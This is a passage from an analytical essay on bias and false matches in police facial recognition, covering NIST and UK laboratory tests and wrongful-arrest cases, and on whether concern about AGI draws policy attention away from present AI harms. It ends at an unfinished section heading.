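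A face-recognition program finds the face in a photograph, and a neural network turns it into a list of numbers called a template. The program compares two photographs by calculating a similarity score from their templates. If the score reaches a threshold, the program reports a match. The system's owner chooses that threshold, as Grother (2026) explains in *Face Recognition*. Grother works at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American agency that tests these programs.

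Developers train a facial-recognition network on many photographs of each person. Training adjusts tens of millions of internal numbers to raise the similarity score for two pictures of the same person and lower it for pictures of different people. If the training pictures include few people from some group, the network may not learn to tell that group's members apart. In an extreme case, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a network that had seen only one Black person would probably treat dark skin as a sign of that person.

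A similarity score is not a probability, as NIST warns in *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), and each developer uses its own scale. The "85 percent match" that led police to Jalil Richardson therefore did not mean there was an 85 percent chance that he was the suspect.

Facial-recognition programs do two jobs. In a one-to-one check, the program compares a person's face with a single stored picture, as a phone does when its owner unlocks it. In a search, it compares one picture, often from a security camera, with all the pictures in a database. Police investigations mostly use searches.

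Either job can go wrong in two ways. A false match links two different people, and a missed match fails to link two pictures of the same person. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between two different people that the program wrongly calls a match. For searches, testers also measure a false alarm rate, which is the share of searches that return a match when the person is not in the database. A stricter threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

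The harm a facial-recognition error causes depends on how the system is used. When NIST published its first large study of bias, Grother said that a phone failing to recognize its owner is "merely an inconvenience", because the owner can try again. A false match in a police search puts an innocent person on a list of suspects.

Police have often searched with no similarity threshold. The program then returns a fixed number of the most similar faces, perhaps eight, even if none is a good likeness. If the culprit is not in the database, every face on the list belongs to the wrong person, and an investigator has to rule them all out.

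### Small error rates in large databases

Suppose police search a database of 100,000 people for someone who is not in it, using a program with a false match rate of one in a million. The chance of at least one false match is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or about 10 percent. If the false match rate is ten times as high, the chance is about 63 percent.

This calculation assumes that the comparisons are independent, which is not quite true, because every comparison in a search uses the same picture and a blurred picture might resemble many people. If false matches cluster in this way, fewer searches than calculated produce one, but those that do tend to produce several. NIST adds that the formula does not work for programs that search without making separate comparisons.

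The average number of false matches is easier to calculate, because it is the number of comparisons times the false-match rate, whether or not the comparisons are independent. The database that British police search holds about 19 million pictures. At one false match per million comparisons, searching all of them would produce 19 false matches on average. To keep the chance of any false match down to 10 percent, the rate would have to be about one in 180 million.

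Differences in false match rates between groups also affect database searches. NIST gives a hypothetical example of a database with 20,000 women and 80,000 men. The false match rate is one in 100,000 between women, one in 10 million between men and zero between a woman and a man. A search for a woman who is not in the database has an 18 percent chance of a false match, compared with 0.8 percent for a man, even though the database contains four times as many men.

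The system's owner usually can't prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each group, because the program can't reliably tell which group the person in the picture belongs to. NIST recommends choosing a threshold strict enough for the group with the most false alarms. This limits false alarms for every group, but the system also misses more of the people police are looking for.

### What the bias studies measured

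"Gender Shades" (2018), the most famous study of bias in this field, tested commercial programs that guess whether a face is a man's or a woman's, not face recognition. For the study, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and ran them through the programs. The programs misclassified up to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft, one of the companies tested, soon reduced its errors on Black women by balancing its training data. The study showed that a product could work well on average and badly for one group, but it did not measure how often face recognition produces a false match.

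In a test that year, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's Rekognition program to compare members of Congress with police photographs. The program wrongly matched 28 members, a disproportionate number of whom were people of colour. Amazon objected that the ACLU had kept the default threshold of 80 percent rather than the 99 percent the company recommended for police work. It also suggested that people of colour might have been overrepresented in the police photographs. The ACLU replied that a product with an unsafe default was dangerous in itself. Amazon's objections make the test a poor measure of the program's bias, but they do not refute the ACLU's point, since a hurried police department might well keep the default too.

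NIST produced much better evidence the following year. Its *Face Recognition Vendor Test Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) tested 189 programs on 18.27 million photographs. In one-to-one comparisons, many programs produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. Some programs developed in Asia had no such gap for Asian faces, which suggests that training data were part of the cause.

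The Security Industry Association replied for the companies that sell these systems in *What NIST Data Shows About Facial Recognition and Demographics*. It argued that the worst programs NIST tested were unlikely to reach the market, which is a fair point. It also cited a program with a false match rate of 0.1 percent for Black women, ten times the rate for white men but still only one comparison in a thousand. That rate is reassuring for a one-to-one check but not for a search, because searching photos of 100,000 Black women would produce about 100 false matches.

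Programs have improved since then. Between 2020 and 2025, the error rate of the best ones on searches of police photographs fell by four-fifths. By 2025, the best program missed the right person about once in 2,000 searches of a database of 1.6 million pictures, at a setting that gave a false alarm in about one search in 300. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a database of 12 million other people, and current programs found him from a full-profile picture taken ten years later.

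Grother says that a search with a leading program will always succeed if the person is in the database, the stored picture is not too old and the new one is good enough. Police often do not know whether the person is in the database, and pictures from security cameras are often not good enough. Even with pictures from an unattended kiosk, the program that was best at matching police photographs missed about one person in 30, compared with one in 500 for police photographs. Very small pictures can cause false matches as well as missed ones. In one of Grother's examples, shrinking a face to 32 by 24 pixels produced a high match score for two different people.

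Facial-recognition programs still produce more false matches for some groups than for others. NIST measures these gaps by comparing good portraits of different people of the same sex, age group and region of birth, according to *FRTE Demographics*. It sets each program's threshold so that about 3 in 100,000 comparisons overall are false matches. In the March 2025 results, according to the Federation of American Scientists, the most accurate program wrongly matched West African women over 65 in about one in 50 comparisons, and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 in about one in 15,000.

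That comparison uses two extremes, and estimates for such narrow groups are unreliable. The averages for the ten most accurate programs are more informative. Their false match rates were about 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35.

Even these averages may exaggerate the differences that matter to an American police department. NIST uses country of birth in place of race, and countries may use different cameras or differ in how often officials mislabel photographs. Brendan Klare, the chief scientist of a face-recognition company, told the Federation that in practice the gap between racial groups was about 1.5 to 1. He has a commercial interest in a low figure, but he may have seen how the programs perform for customers, which NIST's tests do not measure.

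The Federation followed successive programs from eight developers and found that Toshiba, Idemia and Rank One had narrowed their gaps by race, sex and age, while SenseTime's had widened and the others had mixed results. Large gaps are therefore avoidable, and a police force can choose a program with smaller ones, though it can also keep using an old program, as happened in Britain.

### The British police system

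British police forces search the Police National Database about 25,000 times a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests it had commissioned. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national institute for measurement, tested the Cognitec program that police were then using. The government published the full results that December in the laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025).

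The study recruited 401 people from agencies for actors and extras and from the police cadets, and photographed them with several kinds of camera. It mixed their pictures with about 180,000 police photographs, divided equally among Asian, Black and White women and men. It then ran 3,513 searches for people who were in the database and 3,914 for people who were not.

With no threshold, the program put the right person first in all but three of the 3,513 searches. Its false alarms varied greatly with the threshold and with the person in the picture:

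| Threshold | Right person returned | False alarms, all searches | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

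At a threshold of 0.80, the false-alarm rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for White women. At 0.70, it was only about five times as high, but far more Black women would have set off false alarms. The ratio alone can therefore make a system look as if it is improving when it is getting worse.

The exact ratios at 0.80 are uncertain because so few White people set off a false alarm, but the difference between White people and the other two groups is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test pictures were clearer than most security-camera footage, so the percentages may not match those in real investigations.

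A false alarm directly harms someone in the database, whom police may then investigate, rather than the unidentified person in the picture. The two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales. At a threshold of 0.70, White men would be 29 percent of the people wrongly returned at the top of the list, though they made up about 69 percent of arrests among the six groups. Black women would be 9 percent, compared with 1 percent of arrests. The real imbalance is probably smaller, because the test database held equal numbers of each group, while the real one presumably holds many more White men who could be wrongly returned.

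The Home Office says the program is more likely to return the wrong people from some groups only "in a limited set of circumstances". It also says that at the setting police used, the program returned the right person in over 99 percent of searches. In the laboratory's tests, the program reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the differences between groups are clear. The circumstances the Home Office calls limited were therefore probably those in which police ordinarily used the program.

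Police leaders had known about the problem for more than a year. *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Wilding and Boffey) reports that the leaders learned of it in September 2024 and ordered a stricter threshold. The share of searches that produced a possible match fell from 56 to 14 percent. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the leaders reversed the order the next month.

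A stricter threshold would have removed some good leads along with the bad, because poor pictures of the right person also get low scores. Those figures therefore do not mean that three-quarters of the leads were false. But the police chose to go back to the old setting knowing which groups would have more false leads.

Emily Keaney of the Information Commissioner's Office, the data-protection regulator, called it "disappointing" in the *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told her office about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. The APCC, which represents elected police and crime commissioners, concluded that police had been using the technology without adequate safeguards.

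Biometric Update reported in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that Cognitec had made several more accurate versions of its program since the one police were using. The government has instead bought a replacement from Idemia. According to a second Home Office *Summary* (2025), the laboratory found settings at which the Idemia program is very accurate and has no significant differences between groups. This is strong evidence that police can reduce this bias without giving up useful searches if they keep to those settings.

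### From match to release: Robert Williams

In October 2018 someone stole several watches from a shop in Detroit. A security camera recorded a man whose face was partly in shadow. Police had a still from the video run through a face-recognition search, which returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a suburb of the city.

The police had no eyewitness. They showed a set of photographs to an employee of the shop's insurance company, who had watched the video but had not seen the theft in person, and she picked Williams. The police did not check where he had been that day.

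In January 2020, officers handcuffed Williams outside his home in front of his wife and two young daughters. They held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the camera image, he held it beside his face so they could see it was someone else. Prosecutors dropped the case about two weeks after the arrest.

Williams later said, "My daughters can't unsee me being handcuffed and put into a police car." James Craig, then Detroit's police chief, called the case "sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

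Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, change its procedures and review its earlier cases. Detroit police may no longer arrest someone based on a face match alone. They also need other evidence before putting a person identified by the software in a line-up.

The rule about line-ups addresses a weakness in how police had used the software. A search picks out the people in a large database who look most like the culprit. If police then put one of them in a line-up with people chosen in the ordinary way, a witness is likely to pick that person, guilty or not. Because the witness and the software are both relying on the same resemblance, the witness's choice is not the independent confirmation it appears to be.

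### Mistakes by people

Weak police work made several other false matches worse. Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail for an assault on a security guard after a search with a grainy picture of a hooded man. Police later admitted that they had improperly steered the guard towards identifying him. Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant when police arrested her for a carjacking and held her for 11 hours, although the woman in the security footage was not pregnant. In another investigation, New York detectives could not get a match from a poor picture, so one searched with a photograph of the actor Woody Harrelson, whom he thought the suspect resembled.

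One commentator quoted by the Federation of American Scientists concludes that discriminatory results are "stunningly easy" to prevent by requiring police to confirm a match before they rely on it. Under New York's rules, a match is already only a lead and does not justify an arrest. Police there still arrested Trevis Williams after a face match, because the victim picked him from a set of photographs. He was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the man she had first described.

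Human reviewers are also a weaker safeguard than they seem. Grother points out that programs are far better than people at comparing photographs of strangers. People do best with faces they know well, or when they can spot a small feature that rules someone out. They are also worse at recognizing faces of other races and tend to trust a computer's answer, so a reviewer may approve the mistakes she is supposed to catch.

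These cases make it hard to say how much of the harm comes from bias in the software. Most of the people American police are known to have wrongly arrested after a false match were Black, which fits the higher false match rates for Black people in NIST's tests. But those tests and the British one also found more false matches for women than for men, and most of the people in these cases are men. Who the police are looking for and whose pictures are in the database probably matter at least as much as the software's accuracy.

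A program with equal error rates for every group would still sometimes match an innocent person. Checking Williams's alibi would probably have prevented his arrest, however biased the software was. The bias still matters because it affects who most often needs that check. Better software and better police procedure are both worth having, and a legislature can ask for both without first deciding whether the software or the procedure contributed more to the arrest.

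### How many people it has harmed

By March 2026, police in the United States had made at least nine documented wrongful arrests after false face matches, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Police jailed one victim, a white grandmother from Tennessee, for nearly six months over a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could not pay her bills and lost her home.

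Nine is a minimum, because a case becomes known only if someone finds out that police used the software and can show that it was wrong. Police do not always tell defendants about a facial-recognition search, and some innocent people may have pleaded guilty. The count also leaves out people whom police questioned, followed or searched but did not arrest.

Search counts do not help much in estimating the total number of wrongful arrests. New York police made 2,878 arrests with the help of face recognition in the first five years they used it, but nobody has published how many of those people were innocent. British forces made more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024 and reported no wrongful arrests to their national leadership. That is somewhat reassuring, but the forces were reporting on themselves, and nobody knows how many people they questioned by mistake.

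Police and immigration agencies are also using the technology in more places. About one in ten American police departments uses it. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement, which arrests and deports people, uses it to identify people and determine whether they may stay in the country, so a false match could lead the agency to detain or deport a citizen. In late 2025 the British government was preparing to put live face-recognition cameras across the country and to search passport and immigration records for suspects, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Many more searches could lead to more wrongful arrests, even if the programs make fewer mistakes per search.

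Face recognition also does some good. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In 2023, American investigators using it in sex-trafficking cases identified or arrested 68 suspects. These benefits are a reason to regulate how police use the technology, though some cities have banned police use altogether.

Investigators can examine the harm that face recognition has already done, which they cannot do with the harms forecast from AGI. They can name the victims, find the picture that misled the police and work out who failed to check it. They can also measure a program's errors and test whether a new version makes fewer. The example is weaker on scale, because nine known wrongful arrests are few beside the harms that people fear from AGI, or beside most other failures of the American justice system. Critics who rely on it need to show either that many more cases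 are hidden or that a wrong done by the state deserves priority even when few people suffer it.

Ordinary law can deal with part of the problem. Williams won compensation and a change in police rules without a new law about AI. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, used its existing powers to ban the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using face recognition in its shops for five years. Rite Aid had given its staff little training and filled its database with low-quality pictures. Employees followed and accused innocent customers, disproportionately in non-white neighbourhoods, and in one case searched an 11-year-old girl.

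These remedies come late, and they depend on the victim finding out what happened. Williams waited more than four years for his settlement. Rite Aid used its system from 2012 to 2020, and the FTC acted three years after that use ended.

### Other present harms

Critics also cite harms other than biased face recognition. Janet Haven, who directs the research institute Data & Society, told a Senate forum about racially biased medical treatment, arbitrary decisions on benefits and damage to workers' opportunities (Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*). The Dutch benefits scandal harmed far more families than all the known false face matches combined, so it may better show how much damage current systems can do.

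*Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee* (2025), presented to a House subcommittee, describes a program that helps a local government decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The program flagged a disproportionate number of Black families, and social workers disagreed with its risk ratings about a third of the time. The testimony also describes a student-loan company that paid $2.5 million to settle claims by the Massachusetts attorney general, including one that it had failed to reduce the risk of its automated lending decisions disadvantaging Black, Hispanic and noncitizen students.

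Hiring software raises similar worries. Workday's software screens job applicants for many employers. In May 2025 a federal judge in California allowed an applicant to pursue an age-discrimination claim against the company on behalf of other people over 40. The case had not established that the software discriminated. Rejected applicants rarely learn why an employer turned them down, so such discrimination may be even harder to count than wrongful arrests.

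Chatbots that talk to children are a newer concern. In August 2025 more than 40 state attorneys general from both parties warned AI companies that they would use existing law against chatbots that exploit children. Unlike facial-recognition systems, many of these chatbots run on the same general-purpose models that worry people who fear AGI.

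## Does concern about AGI draw attention away from present harms?

Critics who describe wrongful arrests or unfair lending often go on to explain why governments have done so little about them. They put part of the blame on the attention that lawmakers give to AGI. The distraction argument is therefore a claim about cause and effect, and it needs four premises:

1. Attention, money and legislative time are limited.
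2. AGI takes a growing share of them.
3. That share comes from work on present harms and not from other subjects.
4. People lose protection as a result.

None of these four claims depends on how near AGI is. Someone who expects it within three years could accept all four and still think the concern justifies drawing some attention away from present harms, and someone who considers AGI a fantasy could still find that concern about it hasn't distracted anyone.

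### What its proponents say

In June 2023, soon after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the journal *Nature* published an editorial urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Price quotes its conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". According to Swoboda and colleagues, the editors argued that such talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a few technology executives dominate the debate.

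Janet Haven brought the argument to Congress that December, at a Senate forum on "guarding against doomsday scenarios". She said that hypothetical threats from AI were "unprovable and unfalsifiable" and "should not distract Congress" from harms that Americans were already suffering. She pointed out that politicians who worked to prevent nuclear war had clear evidence of what the weapons did to people. She asked senators not to make AGI their main concern, though she did not ask them to ignore it. One of her examples of a scenario without evidence was a machine that finds and attacks weak points in critical infrastructure. AI agents have since broken into several companies' systems, which makes this example less hypothetical, though no known break-in of this kind has shut down a power grid.

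Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry's power, said that stoking fear of what AI might do later can draw attention away from "things that we can do in the here and now". She was talking about the AI policy that Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, was preparing. She was disappointed that the plan relied so much on audits, which would leave poorly funded outsiders to police some of the world's richest companies. She preferred measures like local bans on face recognition. On her account, lawmakers might keep working on present harms but choose weaker tools.

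The argument returned when company leaders called for a slowdown in September 2026. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". She found the timing suspicious because opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing across party lines. A few weeks later, Timnit Gebru complained to Democracy Now! that executives were promoting all-powerful machines "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems". Both doubt the executives' motives, but warnings could distract people from present harms just as much if they were sincere.

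In *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, an interview with Duran (2026), Gebru recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk answered that climate change would not kill every human being, but AI could. Critics do not always have the same neglected problem in mind. In Gebru's story it is climate change, for Lennard it includes data centres and AI weapons, and for Haven it is mostly discrimination and the loss of jobs and benefits. The third premise could be true of one of these problems and false of the others.

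### Attention can grow as well as move

The first premise is plainly true of any one committee, which has a fixed number of staff and hearing days. Legislators also take cues from each other about what matters, so many of them can focus on the same subject at once.

But the amount of time a legislature spends on AI isn't fixed. An hour spent on superintelligence might otherwise have gone to farm subsidies, not to current AI systems. A frightening story about AGI might also lead a senator who had never thought about AI to ask what police are doing with face recognition.

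Suppose a committee holds ten hearings on AI in one year, eight about present harms and two about AGI. The next year it holds twenty, ten on each. The share about present harms has fallen from 80 to 50 percent, but the number has risen from eight to ten. Concern about AGI would still have drawn attention away from present harms if the committee would otherwise have held fourteen hearings on them that year, but not if it would have held only eight.

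The distraction argument depends on how much attention present harms would have received without concern about AGI. Nobody can observe that directly, and most of the available evidence consists of shares and numbers.

### How much attention AGI gets

Senate leaders held nine AI forums in the autumn of 2023. The one Haven addressed was about doomsday scenarios, and the others covered subjects such as jobs, elections, privacy and copyright. One forum in nine is a substantial share for a danger many senators had barely considered a year earlier, but the subject did not dominate the series.

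Evidence from Sweden is more systematic. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) collected opinion pieces published in Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Of the 318 that mentioned AI, 74 were about it. Three academics read those 74 and recorded whether the main argument of each concerned a short-term risk, a long-term risk or no risk. Short-term risks were concrete problems, such as racial bias in police face recognition, while long-term risks were hypothetical or existential.

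Of the pieces, 31 were classified as being about short-term risks, 11 about long-term risks and 32 about neither. Articles about both kinds of risk became more common after ChatGPT came out, but those about short-term risks increased much more. Politicians wrote roughly a dozen of the pieces, none of them on long-term risks. Academics wrote most of the long-term articles, and one mathematician wrote four of the 11. Computer scientists wrote 13 pieces on short-term risks and none on long-term ones.

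In Sweden, concern about present harms grew fastest in the months when the pause letter and the extinction statement made international news. But the sample is small, and the three readers divided the articles among themselves, so it is hard to tell how often they would have disagreed. Opinion pages also show what editors print, which may differ from what ministers and their staff work on.

American state legislatures seem to pay little attention to extreme risks. *Regulating AI* (2026) compares the risks discussed in reports by state committees on AI with those in research papers on how people use computers. Familiar problems appeared at similar rates in both. Misinformation came up in 44 percent of the committee reports and 46 percent of the relevant papers, and excessive reliance on AI in decisions came up in 27 and 32 percent. The reports discussed severe but unlikely dangers significantly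 less often than the papers did. Research papers are an imperfect guide to how much attention a risk deserves, but committees preoccupied with AGI would be unlikely to discuss these dangers less often than the papers did.

*What Washington Says About AGI*, an analysis from January 2026, gives a rougher measure for Congress. It used the AI model Claude to sort public statements by members, and classed roughly 20 of the 535 as "AGI-pilled", meaning that they took the prospect of AGI seriously. LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), a podcast that carried the analysis, adds that Claude found no substantial statement about AI of any kind from 151 members. Claude could have misread some statements, and members may think about AGI without discussing it in public. Even so, fewer than one member in twenty-five seems to have been interested enough in AGI at the start of 2026 for it to distract them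 from present harms.

That changed during the year. By September, Solender was describing a Congress "gripped by AI panic". The second premise is therefore true in the sense that AGI's share has grown from almost nothing, but nobody can say how large it is now, because no known count of hearings, speeches, bills or grants from 2025 or 2026 separates AGI from present harms.

### Does reading about extinction make people care less about bias?

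The only direct experiments on distraction tested the public. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which made it harder to pick out convenient results afterwards.

The researchers assigned participants to one of four groups. Three groups each read five news headlines, with their opening lines, on one topic: AI as a threat to humanity's existence, its immediate harms, or its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. To make the headlines uniform, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real ones in the style of the *New York Times*.

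Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on up to three measures. *Capability* was how likely AI was to cause the problem or be capable of causing it. *Likelihood* was the chance that it would happen within ten years, and *impact* was how significant it would be if it did. The three studies, which had no participants in common, surveyed 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

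The table gives the difference, in scale points, between people who read the extinction headlines and people who read none. The last column shows how often chance alone would produce a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
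|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Immediate risks, capability | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Immediate risks, likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Immediate risks, impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
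| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about extinction. If the headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, they mostly raised those ratings. People in every group also thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

In the second study, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, and the adjusted P value was just above the usual cut-off for significance. The third study, which was larger, did not replicate this. Calculating back from its unadjusted P value of 0.45 gives a probable range for the true effect from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a large fall is unlikely but a small one is possible. The article's title states that these narratives "do not distract", which is a stronger claim than the text's report of no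 *consistent* evidence that they do.

Participants also rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate ones. Few people would say on reflection that a threat to humanity's survival matters about as much as misinformation, so the participants may not have been using the scale to compare how bad the outcomes would be.

A deeper difficulty with applying these results to a legislature is that survey respondents can rate every risk highly, whereas committees have limited time for hearings. A hearing on superintelligence uses time that is then unavailable for one on hiring software. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also collected rankings and offered participants a petition. These measures come closer to a real choice, but their test of the distraction hypothesis uses the ratings.

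The experiments also measured opinions right after people had read five headlines, whereas critics complain about years of coverage and its effects on officials, funders and journalists. In *Nature*'s version of the complaint, the public might worry about bias as much as ever while its representatives worked on something else. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals while leaving open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and expertise. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI create a "visibility gap" around documented harms.

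The experiments are still evidence against one way that concern about AGI could distract from present harms. Voters who hear about extinction do not seem to stop caring about wrongful arrests, so politicians still have that reason to care about them too.

### Evidence from policy, searches and grants

Swoboda and colleagues examine a different form of the distraction argument, in which critics attribute four effects to talk of extinction: more hype and investment, executives dominating policy debates, companies steering discussion towards the future, and politicians writing bills about AI that doesn't exist yet. They ask whether each effect is real, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

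Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion. The simplest explanation for funding and concern about AGI rising together is that ChatGPT impressed investors and frightened some researchers at about the same time. Companies also respond quickly to present harms that embarrass them. In February 2024 Google took part of its Gemini image generator offline after it produced inaccurate and biased pictures, which its chief executive called "unacceptable". Executives have a great deal of influence over policy, but Swoboda and colleagues point out that tobacco and energy executives had it too, without predicting the end of the world.

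They support the claim about politicians with the example of California, where Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk. The example is out of date, because California adopted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act the following year. But the state already had its deepfake laws by then, so it was adding a law about future dangers to its laws on present ones.

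Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the distraction argument is "largely unsupported", though they admit that there can be some trade-offs. For example, removing biased material from training data might be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless to someone worried about an AI takeover. Their analysis is careful, but it mostly shows that critics have not proved that concern about AGI causes neglect of present harms, and it does not rule out that this happens. Risto Uuk, a co-author, works for the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the pause letter.

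They take their figures mainly from a 2023 review by Grunewald, which looked at what happened to other AI issues after the risk of extinction from AI became major news that spring. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. The British government's AI safety summit a few days later fits the critics' account better. Three of its four discussions of risks were about catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organisers said that other international bodies were already dealing with present harms.

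Grunewald also modelled Google searches from January 2022 onwards. A rise of one standard deviation (a measure of typical variation) in searches about extinction from AI went with a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's organisation, and falls of 0.3 for copyright and 0.1 for AI ethics. For most other topics the effect could have been zero. Yet people searched more for both copyright and AI ethics after that spring than before it. These estimates hold only if the model left out nothing important that affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely in the year after ChatGPT. Also, most people who look up copyright are not thinking about AI.

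The grants are easier to interpret. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League a five-year grant of $570,000 in 2021 and a three-year grant of $1.33 million in August 2023, almost four times as much per year. Ford's support for Gebru's institute rose from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

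So organisations that study present harms did not lose their funding as soon as concern about extinction became popular. But the foundations may have made some of these funding decisions months earlier, and no comparable figures are known for later years. Grunewald also worked in AI governance and felt closer to the people worried about extinction. The analysis by Swoboda and colleagues relies so heavily on this review that the two are closer to one piece of evidence than two.

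### What AGI competes with in Congress

The clearest known case of AGI taking over a hearing came at one about U.S. leadership in AI, not present harms. On 25 June 2025, the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing titled "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". According to the official transcript (U.S. Congress, 2025), the committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, played a clip from *The Matrix* of people fighting a machine army and called this nightmare "a wake-up call for Congress". Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* reported that he went on to propose an AGI Safety Act and that Representative Jill Tokuda of Hawaii asked a witness about superintelligence as an existential threat.

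A hearing on competition with China was supposed to be routine, but *Congress asks better questions* quotes an observer, Peter Wildeford, who called it the most serious discussion of AGI that Congress had ever held. The time spent on AGI would otherwise have gone to trade, chips and spying, and almost none of it to wrongful arrests. The hearing still covered China, since part of Krishnamoorthi's warning was that China wanted to dominate AGI.

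Congress pays much more attention to competition with China than to AGI. The January 2026 analysis found members of both parties fixated on it. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026) described it as routine when the chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee spoke that month of "an AI arms race with China". Representative Blake Moore, a Utah Republican, worried that the words were losing their effect. Concern about China is more likely than concern about AGI to crowd out a bill on hiring software. Legislators who believe that regulation helps China have a reason to oppose such a bill, but fear of superintelligence usually doesn't give them one.

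Present harms also compete with each other for attention. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026) analyses what members of 33 parliaments said about AI and work. Job losses and insecure incomes made up 53.1 percent of what they said about threats, and employers' control over workers made up 19.5 percent. When they discussed regulation, the leading topic was copyright and the protection of creative workers and the media, at 36.1 percent, ahead of software that manages employees. Because the analysis covers only AI and work, it cannot show whether concern about AGI drew attention away from present harms. But it does show that one group of workers can lose attention to another for reasons other than AGI.

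Some present harms have had plenty of attention in Congress. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list of AI bills, shows one enacted law as of August 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images shared without the subject's consent, including deepfakes. JD Supra's *AI Trends for 2026* says the Senate approved another bill on sexual deepfakes and both chambers held hearings on how chatbots harm children. In late September 2026, when warnings of extinction were widespread, the only AI measure that Congress seemed likely to take up before the elections concerned electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Lennard feared that the warnings would draw attention away from several causes, including opposition to data centres.

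These measures help children, victims of sexual deepfakes and people who pay electricity bills. Few politicians would oppose helping any of these groups. Someone arrested after a false match, or turned down by hiring software, is in a weaker political position. The critics may therefore be right that Congress neglects discrimination by AI, even though it does not neglect present harms in general.

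The choice of witnesses may matter as well. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied the "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. Industry witnesses take seats that could have gone to a wrongly arrested man or a civil rights lawyer, whether they talk about extinction or medical breakthroughs.

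### Whether anyone has lost protection

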